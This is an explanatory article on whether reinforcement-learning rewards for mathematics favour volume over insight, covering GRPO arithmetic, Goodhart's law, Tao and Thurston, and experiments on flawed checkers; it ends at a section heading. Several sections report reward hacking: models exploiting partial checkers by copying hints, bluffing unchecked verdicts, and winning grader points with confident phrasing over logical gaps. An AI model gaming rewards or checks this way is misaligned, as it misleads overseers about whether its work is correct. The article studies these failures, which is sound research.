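# Whether AI reward signals favour the volume of mathematical output over insight, and the effects on research fields

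## What reward signals measure and what mathematicians want from proofs

Artificial intelligence (AI) models learn mathematics in broadly two stages. They first learn to predict text, including mathematical text. They then practise on problems, while a training process scores their attempts and adjusts the models to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This score is the reward signal, and for mathematics it mostly records whether an answer or a proof is correct. Mathematicians want correct proofs, but they also want to know why a result holds. It is an open question whether training on such signals favours many, long or impressive-looking results over results that help people understand. The answer matters for mathematics and its neighbouring fields because they hire and promote people largely on what they publish.

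If two whole numbers are each a sum of two squares, so is their product. For example, 5 = 2² + 1² and 13 = 3² + 2², and their product is 65 = 7² + 4². The logician Jeremy Avigad (2026) gives two proofs of this rule in *Mathematical Understanding*. The first multiplies out (a² + b²)(c² + d²), adds and subtracts 2abcd, and regroups the terms into (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)². Anyone who knows school algebra can check this proof in a minute and still not understand why the trick works.

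The second proof uses the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi where a and b are integers and i² = −1. The norm of such a number is its product with its conjugate, a − bi, which equals a² + b². A sum of two squares is therefore the norm of a Gaussian integer. The conjugate of a product is the product of the conjugates, so the norm of a product is the product of the norms, which proves the theorem. The same argument, with the square root of −2 in place of i, proves that the product of two numbers of the form a² + 2b² also has that form. Someone who knew only the calculation would have to find a new one for this case. A program that checks correctness gives both proofs the same score.

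### How a score changes a model

A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens, and its parameters determine the probability of each possible next token. In reinforcement learning, the training program gives the model a problem, collects several attempts, scores each one, and changes the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more probable. Nobody has to show the model how to solve the problem. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, state the aim as raising the expected reward over the model's own samples. When the scores come from a fixed rule instead of people's preferences, researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

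The simplest such rule checks only the final answer. In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), the reward is 1 if the answer is equivalent to the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Chen and colleagues split each attempt into a reasoning trace and a final prediction, and their checker compares only the prediction, so a lucky guess after a muddled argument receives the full reward. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero purely on rule-based rewards, and its output mixed languages. According to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), DeepSeek fixed this in the later R1 model with further training on examples and preferences. The episode shows how a quality that earns no reward can decay, although the quality in this case was readability rather than insight.

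Even matching answers takes some care, because the same formula can be written correctly in many ways. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compares a rule-based program with 13 language models as judges of 168 answers. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, reached 95.24% agreement on that test. Using a strong model as the judge mattered most for training where the answers were hard to verify.

Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, so a lucky guess at the answer earns no reward. The theorem starts as a goal, each command (a "tactic") closes the goal or reduces it to smaller ones, and a core program, the kernel, checks the finished proof. In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, Kim and Yun (2026) give a reward of 1 if Lean accepts the entire proof and 0 if it does not. They also tried scoring individual tactics. In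 a failed proof, the tactics before the first error receive one score, and the faulty tactic and everything after it receive another. On the benchmark MiniF2F, with 64 attempts per problem, this raised the share of problems that one prover solved from 56.7% to 59.2%. In an accepted proof, every tactic scores 1, so a needless detour earns as much as the step that contains the main idea.

Much mathematical writing has neither a single final answer nor a Lean version. Developers can score it with a grader, a language model that reads the written argument and awards points by a rubric, or list of criteria. DeepSeek trained its prover DeepSeekMath-V2 using a grader of written proofs, and *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) cites a conference paper on rubric rewards for subjects where no program can verify the result. A rubric for the two-squares theorem might give points for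 the right identity and for noticing that ac − bd and ad + bc are whole numbers. It could also give a point for explaining where the identity comes from. Of the usual rewards for mathematics, only a grader's can reward insight directly. However, a grader judges only the text, so a model in training may find wording that wins the point without the explanation.

Scores from any of these sources can feed the same training method. One in wide use is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which dates from DeepSeek's DeepSeekMath paper of 2024, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The training program samples a group of attempts at one problem and gives attempt i the advantage

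A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

where r_i is the attempt's reward, and the mean and standard deviation run over the group. A positive advantage makes the attempt's tokens more probable and a negative one makes them less so. Suppose the model makes eight attempts, the group size that Chen and colleagues use, and two are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is right, it gets +2.65. Rare successes on hard problems therefore push the model hardest.

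Now suppose all eight proofs are correct, seven using the long calculation and one using the Gaussian integers. Every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. A reward for correctness alone therefore doesn't favour the Gaussian-integer proof, even though it is better. Favouring it would require an additional score, such as one for clarity or brevity.

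Length plays a less obvious role. The full objective that Chen and colleagues and Kim and Yun write out divides each attempt's contribution by its number of tokens. Each token in a wrong attempt of 10,000 tokens is therefore penalised a tenth as much as each token in a wrong attempt of 1,000 tokens, while each token in a right attempt is reinforced more if the attempt is short. The net effect could be longer or shorter attempts. But a correctness score can leave a model writing far more than it needs to. When Chen and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters to solve problems, it averaged 4,458 tokens per problem and 38.9% accuracy. When they trained the same model only to judge its own solutions, it averaged 1,152 tokens and 38.4% accuracy, which is about a quarter of the text with accuracy half a percentage point lower.

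### Insight, output volume and Thurston's measure of success

Insight in a proof is what lets people see why a result holds and use the idea elsewhere. It is easier to test whether people can use the idea than whether they see why the result holds. Avigad argues that understanding consists of abilities, so a person who understands a proof can justify each inference and can also find that proof and others like it. A small example is adapting a proof about a² + b² to a² + 2b². He quotes Henri Poincaré's remark that most mathematicians want to know why the steps of a proof come in one order and not another, as well as whether each step is correct. He adds that, as many authors have noted, formal proofs (written in a language such as Lean) do not convey the understanding that proofs in ordinary prose do.

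Output volume can mean the number of results, the length of a proof or the number of papers, and one can increase without the others. Avigad mentions computer searches that settle a single combinatorial question with a proof terabytes long. He also describes how Richard Dedekind published four versions of his proof of one theorem in algebraic number theory. The later versions added no new theorem, but Avigad finds the changes from version to version illuminating, so a high publication count is not by itself a sign of low insight.

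In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), the topologist William Thurston gave the best-known statement of what the counting leaves out. He wrote that mathematicians are not trying to meet an "abstract production quota" of definitions, theorems and proofs, and that they succeed if their work enables people to think more clearly and effectively about mathematics. His example was the four-colour theorem, which Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976 with a massive computation. Thurston thought the controversy that followed had little to do with doubts about the proof and arose because people wanted to understand it. He compared this to a newcomer to computers printing out the first 10,000 primes and then finding that the printout was not what he wanted.

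By his own account, Thurston helped to empty a field by proving important theorems quickly and explaining them too little, decades before any AI could prove one. As a young man he worked on foliations, which are ways of slicing a space into layers, and proved results faster than he could write them up. He recalled that within a couple of years mathematicians were advising one another to stay out of the subject and graduate students had stopped studying it. He blamed his papers, which assumed a background that few readers had, and the lack of credit left for anybody else, rather than a shortage of good questions. When he moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he wrote notes that tried to convey how he thought, and mailed them to about 1,200 people.

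Thurston also had a stake in the argument. His essay was a reply to Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had used his work as an example of intuition running ahead of written proof, and *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) notes that people who quote him often forget this. Jaffe and Quinn, in *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* (1994), praised the essay but objected that it avoided what they saw as a key issue, the reliability of the published record. Gila Hanna and Brendan Larvor, in *As Thurston Says* (2020), contrast it with the testimony of equally distinguished mathematicians who work with digital tools and describe the practice very differently. Thurston's view is influential, but it is not a consensus. On Jaffe and Quinn's view, a reward for correctness already captures much of the purpose of a published proof.

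Thurston was not against rigour. He wanted proofs clear enough for flaws to stand out, and he expected computers to help. But his judgement that formal proofs were out of reach for the time being and mostly irrelevant is now dated. In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that its new models had formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Thurston had used the same theorem to show how experts come to believe a proof through its high-level ideas, long before anyone can check the details.

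### Training rewards and human incentives

Thurston complained that mathematicians put too much weight on "theorem-credits", the recognition that goes to whoever proves a result first. His complaint was about people and institutions, whereas a training reward is a number computed during a model's training. Credit and reward can each influence mathematical work without the other. A company could train a model for clarity and still publish hundreds of its theorems in a week because the count attracts press coverage. A model could also write tangled proofs because of its training, even for a researcher who only wanted to understand one lemma.

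Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, applies to both publication counts and AI reward signals. A hiring committee can learn something about a mathematician from a publication count until mathematicians start to publish for the count. In machine learning the related failure is specification gaming, which means scoring well on the stated measure without doing what the designers intended. Many papers, including *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), call it reward hacking. One clear example is a written proof that wins a grader's points by using confident phrasing to cover a gap in the logic. But if the developers asked only for correctness, a model that writes a correct proof that teaches nobody anything has done what they asked, and no test for cheating will flag it. This second case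 is closer to what the mathematician Terence Tao has in mind when he argues that goals which once went together in mathematics are diverging.

The companies' announcements show their public incentives. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the launch page for a model released that September, advertises the model's help in solving long-standing open problems and its 98% score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of problems whose answers a program can check. Anthropic put the Fermat formalization in the second paragraph of its announcement, next to two open problems in the physics of black holes. Scores and solved problems fit in a headline, but better understanding rarely does. Anthropic's announcement also mentions that testers found the new models communicated more clearly than their predecessors, so clarity has some commercial value too.

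### What companies disclose about their rewards

Outsiders can see much more of what the companies advertise than of what they reward. OpenAI writes in the training section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model, that its reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning to refine their thinking, try different strategies and recognize their mistakes. The section does not specify whether the reward for mathematics comes from final answers, Lean or graders. In the card's overview, OpenAI attributes better alignment, meaning closer adherence to what its developers intend, partly to changes in its grading during reinforcement learning. This shows that grading matters to the company, but not what earns marks in a proof. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a separate disclosure for European regulators, lists more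 than 10 trillion tokens of text, material from experienced professionals, and synthetic examples for reasoning and other skills, but has no entry for rewards.

Anthropic's case looks similar from the outside. The newsletter article *Behold Mythos!* (2026) lists Claude Mythos 5's training data and methods as undisclosed. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found no meaningful difference between the training summary in the November system card and those in earlier cards. His review also covers a part of the card on reward hacking during training, so Anthropic does report on that problem.

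Detailed knowledge of how rewards shape mathematical output therefore comes mainly from published training recipes, such as those from DeepSeek and university groups. The university experiments tend to use small models. Chen and colleagues trained models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, and Kim and Yun used 7 billion. Such experiments can show how a given reward affects a given model, but applying their findings to GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 requires guessing how OpenAI and Anthropic train their models.

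## Theory: when rewarding proofs also rewards insight

Rewarding correct proofs could also produce insight if correct proofs usually come with insight. Tao (2026) argues in *Mathematics in the Age of AI* that for a long time they did, but that AI may now separate the two. The essay, published in August 2026, was developed from a lecture he gave at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July.

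### Tao's argument

Mathematicians have many goals, which Tao lists as including solving open problems, developing theories, understanding the world, training students and making things of lasting beauty. Progress on one of these goals used to bring progress on the others. Solving a hard problem often required a new technique, which other researchers took up, students learned and textbooks eventually included. Mathematicians could therefore track solved problems and assume that the rest would follow. There were exceptions, such as Thurston's early work on foliations, which solved open problems but led other mathematicians to leave the field.

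Tao argues that if people pursue one goal hard enough, it stops being a good proxy for their other goals, as Goodhart's law predicts. He gives two reasons why AI is particularly likely to cause this. First, generative AI optimises for output that looks satisfactory rather than for the qualities that such an appearance normally indicates, so it is unusually good at finding where a measure differs from what it is meant to measure. Second, the AI industry's financial incentives favour achievements that companies can demonstrate, quote and benchmark, which are the same achievements that mathematicians have used as proxies for their other goals.

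The technical reason applies to some rewards more than others. A proof's appearance can raise its score from a grader but doesn't affect whether Lean accepts it, so the problem with Lean is that a proof can be correct without giving understanding. The commercial reason doesn't depend on training and would hold even if every model wrote clear proofs.

For his argument, Tao asks readers to assume, whether or not they like the idea, that AI tools will soon manage a reasonable share of research-level tasks at a reasonable cost. He then makes five attempts to write down what mathematicians want from problem solving.

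Tao starts with the goal "solve as many unsolved problems as possible", which invites many wrong proofs, so he adds that somebody must verify the solutions. But a proof may be verified without anyone understanding it, including the person who prompted the AI. The Erdős problems database, a website that collects open problems, already holds dozens of AI-generated submissions, some from people who say they are not qualified to check them. Tao therefore adds that authors must explain the proof clearly.

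In a paper written by a person, an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma shows the reader where the difficulty is. Tao calls this natural friction, and worries that AI polish removes it along with the typos, leaving a text that is easy to read but hard to learn from. His example is a page of a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain that he covered in frustrated notes when he was young. He learned how Bourgain thought by struggling through such papers.

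The last two revisions add that the community must digest and accept the result, and that it must enter the definitive theory of the field. The original goal has now become a pipeline with five stages: generating a proof, verifying it, explaining it, getting it accepted through refereeing and publication, and what Tao calls canonicalization. In canonicalization, mathematicians restate a result in its natural generality, replace its first proof with the right one, and connect it to related results. Tao considers this the slowest and most valuable stage. He also points out that AI models learned their mathematics from the work it produced.

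A checker can score the first two stages of this pipeline, and a grader can attempt the third. Acceptance and canonicalization depend on what other people do over years, so no training process can measure them from a finished proof. The Simons Foundation's report on the lecture, *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026), makes a similar division. It says AI is already fairly good at proving and verifying, and that the trouble begins when people have to evaluate and explain the proof.

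Tao's rule of thumb is that a result should stay unpublished unless its authors can show they could give a clear, correct, properly attributed, expert-level talk on it. He would treat a proof that no human can explain as incomplete, even if Lean has verified it. The rule constrains researchers but does not change the training reward. It would limit new published results to those people can explain, but it would also hold back some theorems that are certainly true and that others could use.

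In *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity*, Gangloff (2026) objects that all five stages start from an existing claim and leave out where concepts and conjectures come from. Alan Turing's 1936 paper passed through every stage, but its decisive step came earlier, when he saw that a clerk following a rulebook could be made into a mathematical object. Tao does say that theory building needs a separate analysis. The omission matters here because a reward for proving given statements credits a good new definition only through the proofs it makes possible.

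### How a measure and a goal come apart

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four effects that are all called Goodhart's law. In regressional Goodhart, the measure equals the goal plus some noise, so picking the highest scores also picks noise that happens to raise the score. If the goal and the noise vary equally and follow bell curves, a paper that scores 4 points above average is, on average, only 2 points above average on the goal. Picking high-scoring papers still helps, but the gain in the goal is smaller than the gain in score.

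Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes a measure outside the range where people have observed its link with the goal. When people wrote every proof by hand, a very long proof usually meant a hard problem. We can infer little from that about the proofs of a machine that can write 100,000 lines overnight. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of theoretical problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, adds that extremal effects are harder to anticipate than regressional ones, because behaviour changes sharply as a system scales up.

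Causal Goodhart occurs when optimization raises a measure without advancing the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. If longer answers tend to be better because they are more informative, a model that scores answers may learn to use length as a sign of quality. Selecting answers by those scores will then produce longer answers that are no better.

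In adversarial Goodhart, an agent with its own goals exploits the measure being rewarded. The usual example, which may not be true, is that the British authorities in India paid a bounty for dead cobras, so people started to breed them. If a university pays staff per paper, they may split their work into more papers. A model in training could exploit a grader in a similar way, and experiments with rubrics have begun to test this.

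In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call Goodhart's law weak when optimising a measure further does not help the true goal, and strong when it harms that goal. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between goal and measure, so rare, very large errors in the measure matter more than its typical error.

Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, asks when optimising a measure leaves people worse off than doing nothing. He builds on a model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell in which the world has several good features, resources are limited, and the measure counts only some of the features. Maximising the measure then drives every uncounted feature to its lowest possible value, because any resources used for it could go to a counted one. One of Neth's examples is a department that maximises its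 publication count and so floods journals with variations of the same paper.

Neth also gives a numerical example about happiness and beauty, which works the same way for theorems (x) and explanation (y). The true value is x + y, and limited resources require that 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. A field that starts at x = 3 and y = 3 has a value of 6. If it maximises theorems alone, it ends at about x = 4.25 and y = 0, losing more than a quarter of its value. A field that starts at x = 2 and y = 2 ends at the same point, but its value rises from 4 to about 4.25. His condition for harm, Actual Balance, is that some uncounted feature is above its minimum today and that letting it fall to the minimum would make things worse than they are now, whatever else improved.

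Mathematics plausibly meets this condition, since mathematicians already put a lot of work into explanation and would miss it. But Neth's result concerns the long run and doesn't show how soon the damage comes, and people who notice things getting worse can stop. The result also requires a trade-off between correctness and explanation. A reward for correctness alone doesn't penalize explanation, so on this account it would reduce explanation only if explaining used up time or space the model needs for the proof.

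### Eight attempts at one theorem

Suppose a model makes eight attempts to prove a theorem such as the two-squares rule. Two are correct and explanatory, like the proof with Gaussian integers, four are correct calculations, and two are wrong. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Under GRPO, every correct proof, whether explanatory or calculational, therefore gets the same advantage of 0.25/0.433 = +0.577, and every wrong one gets −1.732.

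Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, prove a general version of this. Once a model produces only correct solutions, its expected reward is at the maximum, no matter how it divides its probability among them. A model that always writes the same calculation scores as well as one that uses every known proof equally often.

Even with equal rewards, the mix of styles can change during training, depending on the update rule. We can treat each style as a single action i with a score z_i and a probability p_i proportional to e^(z_i), the softmax formula that language models use for tokens. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) gives two rules for changing the scores. The plain policy gradient changes z_i at the rate p_i(R_i − R̄), where R_i is the action's reward and R̄ is the average reward. The natural gradient, which measures a step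 by how far it moves the probabilities rather than the scores, changes z_i at the rate R_i − R̄.

| Style | Probability | Reward | GRPO advantage | Change in score, plain gradient | Change in score, natural gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanatory, correct | 0.25 | 1 | +0.577 | +0.0625 | +0.25 |
| Calculation, correct | 0.50 | 1 | +0.577 | +0.125 | +0.25 |
| Wrong | 0.25 | 0 | −1.732 | −0.1875 | −0.75 |

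Under the natural gradient, both correct styles grow by the same proportion, so calculations stay twice as common as explanatory proofs while wrong attempts disappear. Biologists know the same equation as replicator dynamics, in which two types of equal fitness keep their ratio however rare one of them is.

Under the plain gradient, the calculation becomes more likely relative to the explanatory proof. The logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities initially grows at the rate (0.5 − 0.25)(1 − 0.75) = 0.0625, only because the model samples the calculation more often and so reinforces it more often. The advantage compounds, and by the time wrong attempts have fallen from 25% to 1%, the ratio has risen from 2:1 to about 6:1. GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes how fast this happens but not the outcome, because at any moment it scales all three rates equally.

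Lochab and colleagues group solutions by their underlying strategy and derive the same form of drift for GRPO, proportional to the gap between the two probabilities. They also show why a rare strategy seldom recovers. If explanatory proofs make up 1% of attempts, only about 8% of groups of eight will contain one, and the model gets no reward for a proof it never samples. In a toy environment with three correct outputs, training made the model concentrate on whichever output it had preferred at the start.

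Their remedy gives rarer correct solutions a larger share of the credit. With models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, it raised the average share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts by 3.5 to 4.8 percentage points over GRPO. Accuracy on a single attempt fell by about two points for the smallest model and barely changed for the others. So small models lose enough variety for a fix to help. But variety isn't the same as insight, because giving every correct strategy an equal share would protect clumsy proofs as much as illuminating ones.

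The result in this example depends heavily on treating each style as one action. Suppose the calculation comes in four wordings with probability 0.125 each, while the explanatory proof has a single wording with probability 0.25. If every wording is a separate action, the plain gradient favours the explanatory proof, because it is the most common single text. The calculation, which is the more common style overall, wins only if the probabilities of its wordings rise together. In a neural network they partly do, since the wordings share parameters, but experiments would have to measure how strongly. The example also covers only one theorem, whereas in a real model a style learned on easy problems may carry over to hard ones.

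### A bonus for looking thorough

So far the reward has been neutral and any bias has come from the update rule. Now suppose a grader adds 0.1 to the reward for every correct calculation, because its many written-out steps look thorough. The share of explanatory proofs then falls even under the natural gradient. The logarithm of the ratio of calculations to explanatory proofs grows by 0.1 per unit of training time, so after 20 units the ratio rises from 2:1 to 2e²:1, or about 15:1. Explanatory proofs fall from a third of the correct ones to about 6%, and no test of correctness would detect the change.

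GRPO can greatly amplify the effect of a small bonus. Suppose all eight proofs in a later group are correct, and six calculations earn a reward of 1.1 while two explanatory proofs earn 1. The mean is 1.075 and the standard deviation is 0.0433. Each calculation gets +0.577 and each explanatory proof gets −1.732, the same penalty a wrong proof received in the earlier group. The size of the bonus cancels out, so a bonus of 0.01 would give the same values. Hwang and Hwang cite a similar result for groups in which every attempt fails.

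A style bonus that is small next to the reward for correctness is harmless while many attempts are still wrong. Once nearly all attempts are correct, the bonus is the only difference left between them, and GRPO amplifies it by dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards. Some training recipes omit this division and so avoid the amplification, but the model still drifts toward the rewarded style, only more slowly.

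The same arithmetic can favour insight. If the grader gave the 0.1 to explanatory proofs instead, 20 units under the natural gradient would turn a 2:1 majority for calculations into a nearly 4:1 majority for explanatory proofs. But explanation is hard to recognise reliably. In *Data for Mathematical Copilots*, Frieder, Bayer and colleagues argue that datasets which map theorem statements straight to finished proofs leave out most of what a model should learn. They recommend George Pólya's 1949 idea of a "motivated proof", which gives the reason for each step. A grader could then look for reasons as well as correctness, but a model could learn to imitate the reasons too.

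These calculations assume that the grader's bias stays fixed and that nobody intervenes. In practice, developers can revise a grader or stop training early, as Neth recommends. But they would first have to notice that explanatory proofs were disappearing, and they could not see this from the reward curve, which would still be rising.

### When insight pays for itself

Insight may not need a direct reward, because it makes later proofs easier, as the Gaussian-integer proof did for numbers of the form a² + 2b². A model rewarded over a long run of theorems should then learn to look for reusable ideas, because they can save more work than they take to find.

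Bengio and Malkin (2024), in *Machine learning and information theory concepts towards an AI Mathematician*, turn this idea into a training objective. They propose that a new theorem is useful if adding it to the known theorems brings many other provable statements within a few proof steps. They would also keep the collection's total length small, since otherwise a model could store everything. Joining a hundred theorems with "and" gains nothing, because the combined statement is about as long as the hundred separate ones.

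Some logicians already compute something similar for lemmas, the intermediate results that proofs rely on. *Generating Theorems by Generating Proof Structures* (2026) measures a lemma's value by how much a set of proofs would grow if every use of the lemma were written out in full. A training program could use that number as a reward.

Reusing definitions and theorems can shorten mathematics enormously. In *Compression is all you need*, Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026) compared the written length of each entry in mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, with its length after expanding every definition and theorem it refers to. The expanded length roughly doubles with each layer of definitions, while the written length stays about the same. Fully expanded, the longest entry would contain about 10^104 primitive symbols. They conclude that the mathematics people value is the small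 part of all valid deduction that compresses in this way. If so, a system that ignored reusable ideas could not get far into that mathematics.

Whether a reward captures these savings depends on how many later theorems it counts. Suppose an explanatory proof takes 10 hours to find and a calculation takes 1, but the explanation saves half an hour on each later theorem. The reward is one point per theorem and time is limited, so the saved hours leave time to prove more theorems. The explanation takes 9 hours longer to find and breaks even after 18 later theorems, so the reward favours it only if more than 18 of them count. A reward that scores each proof by itself counts no later theorems, so it always favours the calculation.

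Discounting can remove the incentive altogether. If each later theorem counts 6% less than the one before it, the total saving levels off at just under 8 hours, however many theorems follow, which is less than the 9 hours spent. The incentive can also disappear when other people prove most of the theorems that use the idea. If 30 later theorems use it and other people prove 20 of them, the field saves 15 hours for 9 hours of work, but whoever found the explanation is rewarded only for the 5 hours saved on their own 10 theorems. This second problem affects people as much as models, and is close to Thurston's complaint about theorem-credits.

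In *Don't eliminate cut* (1984), the philosopher George Boolos gave an inference whose proof takes a few pages with lemmas but would not fit in the physical universe without them. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, measured how much of the possible shortening proofs achieve in practice, comparing 96 projects from OpenAI's library of AI-written Lean proofs with mathlib. He removed every intermediate claim from each proof, then calculated how much shorter the result would be if every repeated piece were named and written only once. Mathlib's proofs had achieved 73% of the available saving and OpenAI's 31%. For proofs that don't call Lean's automated tactics, which generate a lot of repetitive text, the figures were 86% and 55%.

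OpenAI's proofs also stated many intermediate claims that did not shorten them. Of the proofs with at least ten steps, 40% were longer with their intermediate claims than without them, compared with 13% in mathlib and 26% in two human research projects. If training had taught OpenAI's models to shorten proofs by reusing claims, we would expect a lower share. But the comparison is imperfect. Mathlib's reviewers shorten proofs before accepting them, OpenAI has not disclosed what reward it used, and Aryal's measure detects only exact repetition. It misses a general lemma that a proof applies to several different cases, which is how mathematicians most often reuse an idea.

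Aryal also found that naming repeated pieces could halve the length of only about 2% of mathlib's proofs. Aksenov and colleagues report far larger savings, but they expanded whole chains of definitions and theorems, while Aryal looked inside one proof at a time. Most of the benefit of a good idea evidently comes from its use in other proofs, which a reward based only on the current proof would not count.

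The benefit probably also varies between fields. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) suggests that a self-contained stock of reusable lemmas is harder to build in analysis than in algebra. The half-hour saving in the example is therefore a guess that could be far too high for one subject and too low for another. It also doesn't account for the possibility that one idea opens a new area.

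A useful shortcut for a machine isn't always an explanation for people, either. About three quarters of the intermediate claims in mathlib appear only once in the proof that states them, so they don't shorten it, though they may well help readers follow it. A model rewarded for compression would delete these claims. It would also be rewarded for a lemma that it can apply a thousand times, even if nobody understands it.

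Better models may also need explanations less. If an explanation takes 9 extra hours to find, and faster calculation cuts the time it saves a model on each later theorem from 30 minutes to 3, the break-even point rises from 18 later theorems to 180. Human readers would be no faster than before, so they would still need explanations as much.

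## Training experiments with checkers and graders

The calculations so far assume that a checker accepts only correct work and that a grader has one small, fixed bias. Real checkers and graders make many kinds of mistakes, and training can make a model exploit them more often. Researchers studying this have mostly measured whether answers become more correct or longer, and have seldom asked whether proofs become more illuminating.

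### Checkers that accept wrong answers

A checker that checks only part of an answer rewards any wrong answer that gets that part right. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) deliberately built such a checker. They asked Qwen2-0.5B, a model with about half a billion parameters, to replace each digit in a sequence according to given rules, and checked only the last two digits of its answer. Each prompt contained a hint with the right last two digits but errors earlier in the sequence, so copying the hint earned the same reward as solving the problem.

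Before reinforcement learning, the model learned from a mixture of correct answers (30%), wrong answers that the checker accepts (30%) and wrong answers that it rejects (40%). After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to new problems, but only 2.2% of the answers were correct. A second version of the training also used information about which accepted answers were correct to make accepted errors less likely. The model then got 97.2% right. With audits of only a random quarter of the accepted answers, it got 95.2% right.

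Moya and colleagues also work out when reward and correctness diverge. If the share of answers that the checker accepts rises from 60% to 80%, while the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 10% to 40%, the reward improves but correct answers fall from 54% to 48% of the total. Wrong answers contribute to each update in proportion to their share of the accepted answers, so a common error tends to become more common, much as the majority style did under the plain gradient. A second effect, which depends on how the model represents right, wrong and rejected answers, can strengthen or reverse this trend. In a simulation that began with two thirds of answers accepted, correct answers kept increasing when 10% of the accepted answers were wrong at the start, rose and then fell when 30% were wrong, and fell throughout when 50% were wrong.

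The same paper proves that the training record cannot reveal such a problem. The record contains the prompts, the answers and the checker's verdicts, and it would look the same whichever accepted answers were wrong. The same reasoning applies to explanation if we count an accepted proof as good only when it shows why the theorem holds. We could not learn from Lean's verdicts whether a model's accepted proofs were becoming less explanatory, so somebody would have to read at least a sample of the proofs.

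The digit experiment is close to a worst case, because one trick works on every problem and the model had already practised it. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested naturally occurring errors. MBPP is a collection of short Python exercises with about three tests each, and some wrong programs pass all three. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 of the exercises in two ways that differed only in the reward. One reward used the original tests, and the other a separate set of about 105 automatically generated tests per exercise. Zhang registered the main analyses before collecting the data.

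After 400 training steps, averaged over five runs of each kind, the models trained on the larger test set were 0.20 percentage points better on new exercises. The upper confidence limit for the gap was 0.75 points, well below the 1.5 points Zhang had set in advance as the largest acceptable difference. But the original tests had rewarded many faulty programs. Zhang audited all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extra tests and confirmed bugs in 47.57%. The figures for two other model families were 45.37% and 62.78%.

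The weak tests therefore inflated the reward by 8.37 points without teaching the model to write more faulty programs. Rewarded errors were about as common in the first steps as later, and the models made the same errors before training. In the largest category, all 55 wrong programs were different. This may explain the contrast with the digit experiment, since copying a hint works on every problem, while a bug that three tests miss on one exercise doesn't help on the next. Zhang also cites arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues in which the damage from systematic checker errors depended on the pattern of the errors rather than their overall rate.

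Zhang's result covers only small models, short programs and brief training, and Zhang doesn't claim more. Both studies concern correctness. They suggest that, in mathematics, rewarding final answers is most dangerous when one shortcut gives the right answer to many different problems.

### Rewards for claims that no program can check

A program can confirm a counterexample, but often it cannot confirm that none exists. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies rewards that have to cover both cases. In one of its tasks, a model reads a short Python function and either calls it correct or calls it buggy and gives an input on which it fails. Calling it correct earns a reward of b without any check, while calling it buggy earns r if a test confirms the failure. A model that bluffs by calling a buggy function correct therefore always earns b.

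Suppose the model's counterexamples work with probability p, and each one that works earns a reward r. An honest attempt on a buggy function then earns pr on average, while a bluff earns b, so training should favour honesty when pr/b is above 1. If p = 0.7 and r = 1, for example, a reward of 0.8 for an unchecked verdict is too high. Bottman and Oblomkov tested seven combinations of model and task, covering logic puzzles, code and grade-school mathematics. No run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse, which they define as honesty in at most 20% of the relevant cases.

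Some runs with a ratio slightly below 1 also stayed honest, because practice raised p before bluffing took over. On one logic task with a ratio of 0.95, all four runs dipped and then recovered to between 68% and 85% honesty. When the researchers replaced the checker with random rewards that had the same initial average, better attempts earned nothing extra and all four runs collapsed. Rewarding honest attempts too much caused a different error. At a ratio of 3, the two code models judged only 45% and 52% of correct programs to be correct.

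In the mathematical condition, the unchecked response was "I don't know". The model was right on 70.1% of the training problems it answered, so the rule predicts that it will keep answering if the reward for a right answer is more than 1/0.701, or about 1.43, times the reward for abstaining. Below that ratio, it should gradually stop answering. Rewards can therefore reduce the volume of attempted solutions as well as increase it, depending on how much the developers reward right answers and abstentions.

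These runs measured honesty, but the same structure could arise with explanations. If a grader gave a fixed bonus for any paragraph headed "Intuition", a poor explanation would earn the same bonus as a good one and would usually be easier to find.

### The length bias in GRPO

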